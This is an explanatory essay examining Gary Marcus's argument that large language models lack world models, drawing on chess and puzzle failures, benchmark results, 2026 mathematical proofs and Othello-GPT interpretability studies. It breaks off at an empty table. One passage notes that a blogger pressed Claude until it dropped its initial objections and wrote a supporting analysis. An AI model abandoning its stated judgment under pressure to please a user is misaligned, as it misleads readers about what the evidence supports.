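# Gary Marcus's argument that large language models lack a model of the world

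## What does Marcus claim, and what does he mean by a world model?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, is one of the best-known sceptics of generative AI. Since 2020 he has argued that large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have no explicit, updatable model of the world, and that this makes them unreliable and leads them to present falsehoods as fact.

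### How a language model learns

A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output by repeated arithmetic. In an LLM, the input is a stretch of text, and the output is a probability for every word or part of a word that might come next. During training, a program feeds the network passages from a huge collection of writing and compares its probabilities with the word that follows. The program calculates a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave that word. The penalty is zero when p is 1 and grows as p approaches 0. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, repeating this across trillions of words. To write, the network produces one word, adds it to the text and predicts again. Developers usually train it further on examples of correctly followed instructions, people's ratings of its answers,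 and problems whose answers a computer can check.

In the first and longest stage of training, the penalty depends only on the prediction. For example, given the text "There were two books on the shelf. Ada added one. The shelf now holds", the network does well if it assigns "three" a high probability, whether it does so by keeping count or because "three" tends to follow phrases like these. Much of the dispute is about which of these happens.

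Marcus leans heavily towards the second. In *Not on the Best Path*, an interview with Hoffmann, he granted that LLMs are extremely good at approximating how people use language, but said that approximating a function is not the same as learning it. His example goes back to 1998, when he trained small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which always end in 0. The networks fitted these examples without learning the rule, so they copied some new even numbers correctly but failed on odd ones, where they still produced a 0 as the last digit.

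### Entities, properties, events

Marcus argues that such networks lack what cognitive psychologists call a cognitive model. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) describes this as the knowledge that builds up about a particular state of affairs, such as what someone learns about a friend during a conversation or about the characters in a book. At a minimum, it covers entities, their properties (such as an object's colour or a character's goals), and times and events, such as when one character met another and what each of them knew at that moment.

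Marcus illustrates the idea with a bookshelf, an example he links to the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird's work on mental models. Someone tells you that a shelf is empty and that they then put two books on it, so you form an internal representation of a shelf with two books. When they add another, you still represent the same shelf but change the number of books to three. Your answers to later questions, such as whether the shelf is empty or how many books are left if a friend borrows one, agree with each other because they all draw on the updated representation.

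Terry Winograd built a record of this kind into SHRDLU, a program from around 1970 that answered questions about stacked blocks. SHRDLU stored each block's location and properties, updated them as the blocks moved, and used them to draw inferences. A programmer could look up a block's location in the record. GPT-2, the OpenAI language model that was Marcus's main example in 2020, has no such record, and he says this is why it failed to keep track of where someone had left their dry cleaning.

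SHRDLU's world contained only blocks, though, and Winograd had written it in by hand. Marcus objects to this hand-coding, and he makes the same complaint about Cyc, Douglas Lenat's long-running project to encode common sense, which could reason impressively about *Romeo and Juliet* only because its programmers had already coded the situation for it. He wants systems that derive their models from text or video automatically, and he admits that this is very hard. But if a world model can be learned, then whether an LLM has learned one is an open question, and we can't settle it by looking at how engineers build LLMs.

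Five years later, Marcus had changed his definition slightly to put more emphasis on stability. In *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world* (June 2025), he defined world models as persistent, stable, updatable internal representations of a set of entities within some slice of the world, and treated "world model" and "cognitive model" as the same thing. His examples were now mostly software: a database of people and their addresses, a video game's map and inventory, and a chess program's board. He also included an ant's running estimate of its position, which lets it walk straight home after wandering. He wrote that such models need not be complete or always accurate, but must be trustworthy.

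An ant's world model is just a few numbers that it constantly revises. If that counts as a world model, then the claim that LLMs have no world model of anything is very strong, and finding one comparably simple model inside a single LLM would refute it.

### Three wordings

Marcus's thesis predates the 2020 paper. In *Rebooting AI* (2019), Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis described how a person reading a scene from the children's novel *Farmer Boy* gradually builds up a representation of the boy Almanzo, a wallet, a Mr Thompson slapping his pockets, and the relations among them. In an October 2023 essay, *muddles about models*, Marcus summarized the book as arguing that AI is unlikely ever to be trustworthy if its makers keep skipping the step of giving it explicit cognitive models of the world. In the 2020 paper, he made a prediction that he called its "strongest, most central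 claim": systems that do not represent and reason over detailed, structured, internal models of the external world "will forever resemble GPT-2", right about some things and undependable whenever circumstances differ from the training data.

In these texts, Marcus claims variously that LLMs have no *explicit* model of the world, that they have no model, and that they have no *good* model. He makes all three claims in both 2020 and 2025, so he did not start with the strongest and retreat to the weaker ones as LLMs improved.

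| Wording | February 2020 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No explicit model | "without any explicit cognitive models of the world" | "no explicit models of the world at all" |
| No model | "no representation of the properties of individual entities" | "LLMs lack world models" |
| No robust model | "its representations are thin and unreliable" | "Without robust cognitive models of the world" |

The essays in between vary in the same way. In June 2022, Marcus answered the blogger Scott Alexander in *What does it mean when an AI fails*. He accepted that newer models got several of his examples right, but said the underlying problem was still "a lack of cognitive models of the world". In October 2023, he allowed that ChatGPT might represent a chess position in some sense, but not as a "semantic model that could be used in flexible ways". The later statement leaves room for a limited kind of model,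 which the earlier one denies.

A blunder can show that a system's world model is not robust, but not that the system lacks one. People with good maps still take wrong turns, and Marcus himself says that world models may be inaccurate.

In December 2025, Marcus was still arguing, in Marketplace's *large language models versus world models* (2025), that world models are key to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as flexible as a person. In spring 2026, he referred back to the 2020 paper in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* and again asked for a general-purpose system that can "induce what is needed for the particular occasion". He argues there in terms of planning and generalization, without using the phrase "world model". The essay is about his preferred remedy, combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

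### Four claims

Pulled apart, the argument contains four claims:

- The *design claim*: engineers build LLMs without an explicit world model.
- The *absence claim*: training does not produce anything inside an LLM that does the job of a world model. A weaker version holds that what training produces is too partial or fragile to do the job.
- The *causal claim*: this lack is why LLMs hallucinate, meaning that they present false statements as fact, and why they are unreliable.
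- The *necessity claim*: reliable general AI requires structured internal models of the world that the system can reason over.

Anyone can check the design claim against a model's specification. A table of entities in the blueprint, with a routine for revising it, would refute the claim. The standard design has no such table, only layers of weights and a training procedure that scores the output, so the claim is close to true by construction. It needs one qualification, because companies often wrap the network in ordinary software. Marcus, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, made this point in April 2026 about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whose core he described as in large part an IF-THEN conditional with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. The design claim is about the network, then, and may be false of a product built around it. (A set of IF-THEN rules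 is not yet a world model either. It can steer a program without keeping a record of any entity.)

None of the other claims follows. SHRDLU had a record of its blocks because Winograd put it there. A trained network's contents depend on what lowered the penalty during training, and keeping count of the books on a shelf is one way to lower it. Marcus treats the two questions as one when he writes that you cannot point to the place in an LLM where everything about Mr Thompson is stored. That may be because no such place exists, or because nobody has yet worked out how to find it. He also calls the network a black box, which is consistent with either explanation.

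Evidence on the absence claim has to come from both an LLM's behaviour and its internal activity. It counts in Marcus's favour if the LLM's answers about one entity contradict each other as the phrasing changes, or if researchers search the network's internal activity and find nothing that tracks the entities under discussion. Researchers would have evidence against him if they found an internal record that tracks the state of some small world, altered it, and saw the output change to match. They need to alter the record because one that doesn't affect the output isn't functioning as a model. Marcus is right to insist on this when he writes that a model nobody can use for anything further scarcely deserves the name. One solid case would refute the strong version of the claim, and he has conceded a possible one, a network trained on the board game Othello. The weak version is much harder to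 refute because that would require showing that the records are broad and stable as well as real.

Testing the causal claim requires a comparison. If engineers gave an LLM a reliable record of some subject, changed nothing else, and the false statements about that subject stopped, Marcus would have good support. It would count against the claim if a network's internal activity carried the correct fact while its output was false, or if training that rewards admissions of ignorance sharply cut hallucination without changing the information stored in the network. Marcus argued in 2025 that an LLM hallucinates because it has no database of cities and populations and has to reconstruct such facts from scattered bits of text. LLMs are designed without such a database, but his conclusion also depends on the absence claim, because a network that had learned a stable equivalent would not have to reconstruct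 the facts each time.

To argue that world models are necessary, Marcus points partly to people and animals and partly to systems that work without such models. DeepMind's DQN learned to play the Atari game Breakout at a superhuman level with no explicit representation of the paddle, the bricks or the ball's velocity. When other researchers moved the paddle up a few pixels, the performance of this kind of system collapsed. Marcus concludes that learning without models works in closed domains but generalizes badly beyond them. In a footnote, he considers the objection that such systems might generate internal models, and replies that their poor transfer to new circumstances undermines any strong claim of that sort. This is a fair answer for systems that transfer poorly, but it becomes weaker as more systems transfer well.

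Marcus offers the necessity claim as a conjecture. A reliable, general system with no structured internal model would refute it. But if researchers found learned structure in a reliable, general system, Marcus could count that as confirmation, so the claim has little content until someone specifies how structured and explicit the model must be. The necessity claim could also be true while the absence claim is false, if reliable AI needs world models and training produces them in LLMs.

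### Records and transition functions

Other researchers often use "world model" differently. In reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting, it usually means a transition model, a function that predicts an environment's next state from its current state and an action. In the bookshelf case, Marcus's world model is the record (this shelf, these two books), while the transition model is the rule that adding a book to a shelf of k books gives a shelf of k + 1. A physics engine, his preferred comparison, has both a list of objects and the laws governing how they move. Because Marcus requires the record to be updated, his account also needs some such rule, but it adds a lasting list of entities.

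Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, uses the term in a way closer to the transition sense. 蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, reports that he cannot imagine an agent that does not foresee the consequences of its own actions. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that LeCun also thinks LLMs are a dead end. He and Marcus can therefore agree that LLMs lack a world model even if they don't agree on what is missing. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the label has also spread to video generators and learned simulators, among other things.

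Marcus takes up the difference in a footnote to the June 2025 essay, in response to a recent DeepMind paper. He does not name it, but the date and his description fit Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*. They prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a transition model, whatever its architecture or training. The proof sets the agent either-or goals and looks at which alternative it pursues. An agent that performs close to the best possible level has to favour the likelier alternative, so enough of these choices reveal the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another. Suppose the agent can handle sequences of up to n sub-goals, and its chance of success is never more than a fraction δ below the best achievable. Then the error in the recovered probability is at most

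√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If a transition has a probability of 0.5, an observer can estimate that probability to within 0.1 from the choices of an agent that performs perfectly on sequences of 51 sub-goals. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent, the margin widens to about 0.14. An observer can learn nothing about the probability from an agent that is competent only at immediate goals.

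The theorem supports the necessity claim if "world model" means a transition model. It also gives a reason to doubt the absence claim, because an LLM agent that reliably achieved many-step goals in some domain would, if it met the theorem's assumptions, contain a transition model of that domain even though nobody had built one in. Those assumptions are strict: the world is finite, its rules are fixed, and the agent sees all of it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to worlds the agent sees only in part, and shows that it also holds for less general agents.

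Marcus says the DeepMind work "converges to a degree" with his argument, but he suspects that such functions will not be enough for AGI. He has a point that the two senses of "world model" differ. The proof starts from a list of states that the mathematician supplies and uses an outside procedure to recover probabilities from the agent's choices. It does not show that the agent keeps a record of particular things and consults it. The two senses differ less when part of the world is hidden, since an agent that cannot see the shelf has to keep track of the count from what it heard earlier. In the same footnote, Marcus grants that the definition of "state" is open and that a broad enough definition might cover any sort of model, including his own.

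## Do the mistakes he cites show that a world model is missing?

Most of Marcus's evidence for the absence claim consists of mistakes, and he reasons from each one in the same way. He argues that a system with a model of the situation would not make the mistake, so an LLM that makes it has no such model. The conclusion follows if the premise is true, so the question is whether a system with a model could make the mistake anyway.

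### From dry cleaning to chess

The early cases come from GPT-2. Marcus presented some of them at a conference in December 2019 and repeated them in the 2020 paper. In one, someone had dropped clothes off at the dry cleaner's the day before and not yet picked them up, and the question was where the clothes were. GPT-2's output was "at my mom's house". In another, six frogs sat on a log, two left and three joined, and GPT-2 gave the total as seventeen. Both answers are of the right kind, a place and a number, but both are wrong. Marcus attributes the errors to GPT-2's lack of any record of the clothes or the frogs.

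By 2025 Marcus was finding similar trouble in much stronger systems. *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* describes his games of tic-tac-toe against Grok 3, which Elon Musk had called the smartest AI on earth. The only change was that the players wrote y and z instead of X and O. Marcus won in four moves. Grok 3 didn't notice the three in a row and kept playing, then lost twice more. Marcus conceded that o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers, might have done better.

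Marcus thinks chess is the best example because an LLM has every advantage there. The rules haven't changed in a long time, many web pages explain them, and the training data probably include millions of games. ChatGPT can also recite the rules. When Marcus asked whether a queen can jump over a knight, it said no and explained why. But in a game that a reader sent him, it tried to make that move.

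Marcus argues that LLMs get through the opening by imitating recorded games. Only 20 positions are possible after White's first move, so a program can reply with whatever usually comes next. By the middle of the game there are billions of possible positions, few of which have been recorded, and the models start making illegal moves. In a conversation with the former world champion Garry Kasparov, covered in The Decoder's *Gary Marcus calls the belief in LLM understanding*, he similarly said that the models repeat the rules but have no sense of what is happening on the board.

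At Marcus's request, the computer scientist Mathieu Acher tested o3 at chess and forced it into illegal moves after as few as four moves. In one game, o3 tried to capture a knight with a pawn that could not legally move because it was shielding o3's king from the black queen. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Marcus (2025) reported in *GPT-5* that Acher had found that the model still struggled with the rules. Marcus concluded that it "still fails in all the same qualitative ways as its predecessors".

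### The exchange with Scott Alexander

In June 2022, Alexander tried Marcus's old examples on a newer version of GPT-3. According to Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, the newer model correctly answered between five and seven of nine questions that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly the answers are marked. Of six that the original GPT-3 had failed, it got four right and got half credit for a fifth. It now correctly placed the clothes at the dry cleaner's. For the first set, Alexander also tried a question similar to each original, in case OpenAI had trained the model on Marcus's published examples, and saw no sign that it had.

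Alexander concluded that Marcus might be right that LLMs lack something people have, but that these examples couldn't show it, since each one disappeared within a year or two. (By his own marking, not all of them did.) He also blamed some of the mistakes on the questions. GPT-3 continued "I grew up in Trenton" with a claim to speak fluent Spanish, which is faulty reasoning but a plausible continuation, because Americans writing in English rarely mention that they speak it. When he made clear that he wanted the most likely first language of someone from Trenton, GPT-3 answered English.

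Marcus replied that correcting the examples had not fixed the underlying fault, and his co-author Ernest Davis spotted a flaw in the retest. Alexander had tried only the questions that the older model got wrong, so he could not have noticed if the newer model did worse on the others. Davis tried the full set that he and Marcus had used in 2020 and found a smaller improvement, because the newer model corrected some old mistakes but did worse on some other questions.

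This is a good objection to Alexander's scores, but it also weakens Marcus's inference from mistakes to a missing world model. If a model's mistakes come and go from one version to the next, any single mistake is poor evidence of what the model lacks. Marcus partly conceded this when he wrote that, with so little access to the systems, he and Davis could develop only "a pretty good hunch".

In a second reply on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander set out much the same inference and rejected its first step. He asked a five-year-old the same questions, and she got 73% right, against 63% for GPT-3. He argued that nobody would say the child lacks some faculty that adults have, because she does what they do, less well. He made the same point about people who are dreaming or not concentrating. One child and a short list of questions can't establish how GPT-3 compares with children, but they are enough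 for a counterexample, since she presumably has a model of her surroundings and still got about a quarter of the questions wrong. Marcus could reply that the kind of mistake matters more than the number, since few five-year-olds would count seventeen frogs.

It is harder to say what result would count against Marcus. He offered to bet that he and Davis, given unrestricted access to GPT-4, would find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. Alexander declined because he also expected them to find such failures, so the bet could not have settled their disagreement. Marcus also wrote that LLMs on their own are inherently weak at understanding the physical and psychological world. He added, "If that ever changes, I can retire," but named no score that would show it had changed.

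He came closer in August 2025, when he said he would have been impressed if GPT-5 had gone a week without people finding loads of ridiculous errors. But the number of errors people find depends on how many people are looking. If a system answers 100 million questions a day and makes one absurd mistake in every million, its users will see 700 absurd mistakes in a week.

A fairer test would compare how often LLMs and adults make mistakes on a sample of new questions. The questions could come from the categories that Marcus and Davis listed in 2020, which included physical, social and practical reasoning and keeping track of objects and people. If an LLM did at least as well as the adults, even when the questions were reworded, its behaviour would no longer support the claim that LLMs lack a world model. Alexander made a roughly similar forecast in 2022, giving a 66% chance that before 2030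 some language model would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning, and might for example beat a ten-year-old.

### What an illegal move can mean

A chess program could have a model of the board and still play an illegal move. The model might be incomplete, with most of the pieces in the right place but one bishop missing. The model might be complete, but the program might not use it and instead play a move that is common in similar games. Or the program might use the model but make an error in working out what follows from it.

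The o3 case could be an error of this last kind. To see that the pawn can't move, a player has to know where the pieces are and work out what would happen to the king if the pawn moved. People make this mistake with the board in front of them, and the laws of chess penalize illegal moves because tournament players sometimes make them. The queen that jumped over a knight is better evidence for Marcus, since a player only has to know that the knight is in the way.

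A model that rarely makes illegal moves can still make one in many of its games. Suppose the chance of an illegal move is p on every turn and errors are independent. The chance of getting through n moves without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, about 33% of 40-move games contain an illegal move, and if p is 0.1%, about 4% do. Yet it is hard to see how a system with no information about the position could pick a legal move even 99 times out of 100. We therefore can't conclude much from a forfeited game until we know how often illegal moves occur and where.

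If illegal moves were random slips, they should occur about as often in familiar positions as in unfamiliar ones of similar difficulty. Marcus's explanation predicts that they will be concentrated in positions where recorded games don't help the model.

### Chess in 2026

The evidence on this point favours Marcus. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) compared positions by how much relevant precedent a model could have seen in training. Models made illegal moves steadily more often as precedents became scarcer, and in the least familiar positions at least 70% of every tested GPT model's moves were illegal. The quality of the legal moves also fell as precedents became scarcer.

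However, these tests mostly ran each model at its lowest reasoning setting, which meant minimal effort for GPT-5 and no extended thinking for Claude Opus. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o have no such setting.) The results therefore show how poorly the models do in strange positions with little or no reasoning, and leave open what they could do with more.

Whole games give a milder picture. ChessBench gives each model a coherence score, which is the share of its moves that are legal multiplied by the share of its games that contain no illegal move. *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, a blog post by jonathan (2026), links ChessBench to the machine-learning engineer Benjamin Brumfield. The table shows the five highest coherence scores as of July 2026, from *ChessBench* (2026), an analysis published with the post. The third column is an estimate that assumes 40 moves a game and independent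 errors, so that coherence equals (1 − p)⁴¹, where p is the chance that a move is illegal. Elo is the usual scale of playing strength, on which grandmasters score about 2500 or more.

| Model | Coherence | Estimated illegal moves per 1,000 | Elo on ChessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.915 | 2 | 1029 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.890 | 3 | 1119 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.810 | 5 | 1149 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.764 | 7 | outside the top five |
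| o3 | 0.716 | 8 | outside the top five |

On these figures, at most 8.5% of GPT-5.4's games contained an illegal move. Acher could force o3 into an illegal move within a few moves, but over ordinary games even o3 would make fewer than one illegal move in a hundred.

The analysis concludes, as Marcus does, that the models fail to maintain an adequate internal model of the board, and it attributes their novice-level play to this failure. Anthropic's chatbot Claude wrote it, and the blogger describes pressing Claude until it dropped its initial objections, so the argument deserves less weight than the figures. The figures also don't fit the argument very well. GPT-5.4 ranks first at avoiding illegal moves but fourth in playing strength, while Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks third at avoiding illegal moves and first in strength. If losing track of the board were the main reason for weak play, the two rankings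 should be more alike.

The analysis relies most on an experiment in which Claude Opus chose a legal move 8% of the time unaided and 73% of the time when given a list of the legal moves. The improvement suggests that working out which moves are legal is a large part of the difficulty. But choosing from a list requires no model of the board, so the remaining 27% of failures must have some other cause, perhaps a misread instruction or an answer in the wrong format. The experiment also can't distinguish lacking a model of the board from having trouble deriving legal moves from one, as the analysis acknowledges. And the unaided rate of 8% is so far below the scores in the table that the conditions must have been very different, though the analysis doesn't describe them or name the version of Opus.

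Other researchers have tried to separate these kinds of failure. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 models against an opponent that moves at random, and measured move legality and hallucinated actions separately. A model that issues a nonexistent command may still represent the positions of its pieces correctly. According to The Spectator, the quality of play at a 2025 exhibition tournament between leading LLMs was "woeful", but most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves.

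The chess results support the weaker version of the claim that the models lack a world model. Whatever the models use in place of a board works for most of an ordinary game but breaks down in unfamiliar positions, at least when they have no time to reason. The results make it unlikely that the models have no representation of the board at all, though confirming this would require looking inside the networks.

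### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Marcus and Davis tried about 150 examples on GPT-3 in 2020 and published them all. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google ran a larger and more systematic test of the same sort in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026). They started from LLM blunders that people had shared widely on social media and wrote new questions of the same kinds. They kept a starting question only if people could easily answer it, a failure would look absurd, and at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. The finished exam has 544 prompts, in families of four close variants.

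In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues reported results for 18 models. The five best answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Because the questions were chosen from ones that models had gotten wrong, these scores probably understate how often the five are right about simple things in general. When a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants, the average for the same five fell to 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. One of the weaker models scored 18.6%.

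Marcus would predict that a system with no stable record to draw on would change its answers with the wording. But a small error rate alone produces a drop like this. If errors were independent, a model that was right 97% of the time would get four questions in a row right 89% of the time, and sixteen in a row 61% of the time. The five best models also solved every family when one success in repeated attempts was enough, so they seem to have the ability but use it unreliably. Marcus can fairly reply that his definition requires stability, so working on most tries is not enough.

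Most of the remaining errors were unlike his early examples, since 73% of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception. One prompt requires the model to count the coffee mugs in a photograph that have no steam rising from them, and another to name the colours of particular letters in a neon sign. A model that misreads the picture makes its mistake before it has anything to keep track of. Extra reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text. Only 16 of the 544 prompts test common sense about the physical world, and 8 test cause and effect, so the exam provides little evidence about problems like his dry cleaning and broken bottle examples.

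### The forecast and the mathematics of 2026

Marcus predicted that systems without structured internal models would "forever resemble GPT-2" and be unreliable outside their training data. Two years later, he saw "zero qualitative change" between GPT-2 and GPT-3. In December 2025, he argued that LLMs were not delivering the revolution their developers had promised and probably never would, as reported in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025).

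Nine months later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had resolved the famous Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up". Quanta Magazine described the agents as working autonomously under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, and reported that the proof had passed a check in Lean, a programming language for verifying proofs. OpenAI released a broad range of further results on 6 October. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, produced with Anthropic's models. The original hypothesis, about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers, had been open since 1859.

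Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, gave the length of Alpöge's proof as 17.4 million lines of Lean. The title is a joke about "stochastic parrots", a 2021 label implying that LLMs only recombine text they have seen. Similarly, Marcus in 2022 attributed the progress of newer models to "richer parroting of larger corpora".

Marcus (2026) responded to these results more carefully than that in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*. He said that OpenAI's system might be "a legitimate step toward AGI", or might only be a clever use of Lean and synthetic training data, with no generality. He complained that nobody outside the company could tell, because OpenAI had not disclosed the system's design, its procedure or how often it failed.

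Two days after Alpöge's announcement, Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), but gave several reasons not to generalize from it. Alpöge had guided the work for months. The proof relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formalized mathematics that hundreds if not thousands of people had built. Answers in mathematics are easy to verify, unlike those in most other fields. He noted that he had predicted in 2024 that verifiable methods would help mathematics most. He compared the proof to Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov in 1997, a feat of brute force that led to little else.

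The point about human guidance is strong for the Riemann proof, but it applies less to Navier–Stokes, where the agents worked more independently. The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general-purpose model that people also use for writing and programming. Lean can reject a bad proof, but something has to come up with a good one, and the training data contained no proof of these results for a model to copy. Marcus expected such systems to fail when they had to depart from their training data in this way.

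Verification limits what we can learn about reliability from the proofs, because a system with a checker can fail thousands of times and keep the one attempt that passes. Marcus was right to ask OpenAI for an error rate, since one can't be calculated from selected examples, whether they are the published theorems or the mistakes he quotes in his essays.

The forecast that the systems would resemble GPT-2, which could not count frogs, has failed, if it applies to these systems at all. The forecast that they would be unreliable has held up better, since even the five best models in Kelly and colleagues' tests were inconsistent on about one family of easy questions in seven. But the forecast covers only systems that do not "represent and reason over" structured internal models, so Marcus could say that it excludes the systems behind the new proofs. He could argue that Lean and mathlib supply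 the structure, as his comments on the Riemann proof suggest. He could also say that the networks have learned models of their own, but then he would have to give up his claim that they lack them.

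## What do studies of the networks themselves show?

Researchers can test whether a network has learned its own model of the world by recording the numbers it computes as it runs and searching them for the state of that world. An LLM's world is everything people write about, and nobody can list its true state. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) therefore trained a small network on the board game Othello, whose world is a board of 64 squares.

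### Reading the board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can change discs across the board, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which player holds each square.

Li and colleagues called their network Othello-GPT. It has the same basic design as GPT-2 but only eight layers, or successive rounds of calculation. They trained it only to predict the next move, using 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was written as a list of move names such as E3, D3, C5. The training data did not include the board, the colours of the discs or the rules.

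After training, the network's top choice was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memorizing games can't explain this. Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and retrained the network without any game that began with it, which removed a quarter of the game tree. Its top choice was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

Li and colleagues used probes to look for a representation of the board inside the network. A probe is a small classifier that predicts one fact from the network's internal activity, in this case whether a given square is black, white or empty. They ran games through the trained network and recorded the 512 numbers that each layer produced after each move. They then trained probes to predict the true board from these numbers and tested them on recordings they had held back.

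Linear probes, which only multiply each number by a fixed weight and add up the results, got at least 20% of squares wrong, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell was not impressed at first. She explains in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025) that a nonlinear probe may itself be powerful enough to compute the board. If the network's activity were just a compressed list of moves, such a probe could turn the list into a board, and the network would wrongly appear to represent the board. The comparison with an untrained network partly answers this objection, because that network's activity also preserves some information about the moves. But a trained network might preserve a much cleaner list.

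Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed most of the doubt by changing the probe's labels. Othello-GPT represents a disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. The same activity means black on one turn and white on the next, and a linear probe can't change how it reads that activity from turn to turn. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes read 99.5% of squares correctly. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum, which can't track which discs have flipped over dozens of moves, so the network must have tracked them. Mitchell and some collaborators tried to disprove the result, failed, and were impressed by it.

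### Editing the board

Even a perfect probe shows only a correlation, since the network could encode the board without using it in any later step of the calculation. Researchers can test whether the network uses it with an intervention, a deliberate change to the network's internal activity.

Nanda and colleagues took 1,000 unfinished games and chose one square to alter in each. They had already used the linear probe to find the direction in the network's activity that corresponds to "mine" for that square. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, they added a multiple of that direction to the activity at every layer, without changing the list of moves given to the network. They then compared the network's top-ranked moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed.

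Without the edit, the network's moves averaged 2.72 mistakes by this standard, because they suited the real board. With the edit, the average fell to 0.10. Edits that erased a disc worked even better, averaging 0.02 mistakes. This is stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy because the experimenters changed only the supposed representation of the board, and the moves changed as the rules of Othello require. Li and colleagues had also edited the network's activity to represent positions that no legal game can reach, and its moves fitted those positions too, although it can't have seen them in training.

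However, Othello-GPT does not keep one board and revise it, as SHRDLU did. A game can last 60 moves, and a network with eight layers can't apply 60 changes one after another, so it has to compute the position from the list of moves. Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. It may be using shortcuts, since an empty square is more likely to be a legal move late in the game. Edits to the board still worked in late positions, with 0.11 mistakes on average, so the shortcuts don't replace the board entirely.

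The result also depends on the training data. Li and colleagues trained another version of the network on about 112,000 championship games, and its top choice of move was illegal 5.17% of the time. Their best probe misclassified 9.4% of its board squares. This network had far fewer games to learn from, and strong players avoid many positions that random play reaches. Either difference could explain the errors, and the experiment doesn't show which one does.

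Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama 2 and Mistral. With the full training data, all seven got the next move wrong less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to produce two moves, 2.8% to 6.2% of their answers were wrong, far more than the 0.2% expected from repeating the one-move error. Prior training on ordinary language didn't help. More than one network can therefore learn to track the board, but these results give no sign that what an LLM learns from text prepares it to do so.

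### Rules of thumb

Student researchers in a training programme run by Nanda examined how Othello-GPT works out the state of the board. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), they conjectured that the network combines many narrow rules, each tied to a small part of the board, and has no compact procedure for flipping discs. In one example described by Mitchell, if A4 was the last move and B4 and C4 are occupied, a particular unit pushes the network towards marking B4, C4 and D4 as "yours". Such rules are sometimes wrong or contradict each other, but together they nearly always produce the right board.

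Mitchell compares this with Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' motions with circles upon circles. She doubts that the rules amount to an abstract model, since they would be useless on a 10×10 board. A commenter on the students' report replied that a bag of rules may be close to the best method available to a network of this design.

The finding is about how the network updates its representation of the board, so it doesn't show that the network lacks one. It supports Marcus's weaker claim that what training produces is too fragile. Rules tied to particular squares should fail in positions with few training examples, and LLMs do make more illegal chess moves in such positions.

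### A city and a solar system

A network can also make legal moves without much of a model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, imagine a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random knows nothing about the board, but its move is legal in more than 99% of positions because the columns are hardly ever full. (Othello is less forgiving, as the untrained network's 93% error rate shows.)

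Vafa and colleagues therefore devised a stricter test and applied it to networks trained on routes between real taxi pick-up and drop-off points in Manhattan. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. The networks did very well by the usual measures. Nearly all their turns were legal, linear probes identified the current intersection correctly at least 91% of the time, and the network trained on shortest paths found the shortest route for 97% of new trips.

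The stricter test takes two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. Any continuation possible after one route is also possible after the other, so a network with a proper map should allow the same continuations after both. The "same-place score" in the table measures how well the network does this, with 1 as a perfect score. The last four columns show the share of trips that stayed valid when random legal turns replaced some of the network's choices.

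| Training routes | Number | Same-place score | No detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 50% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
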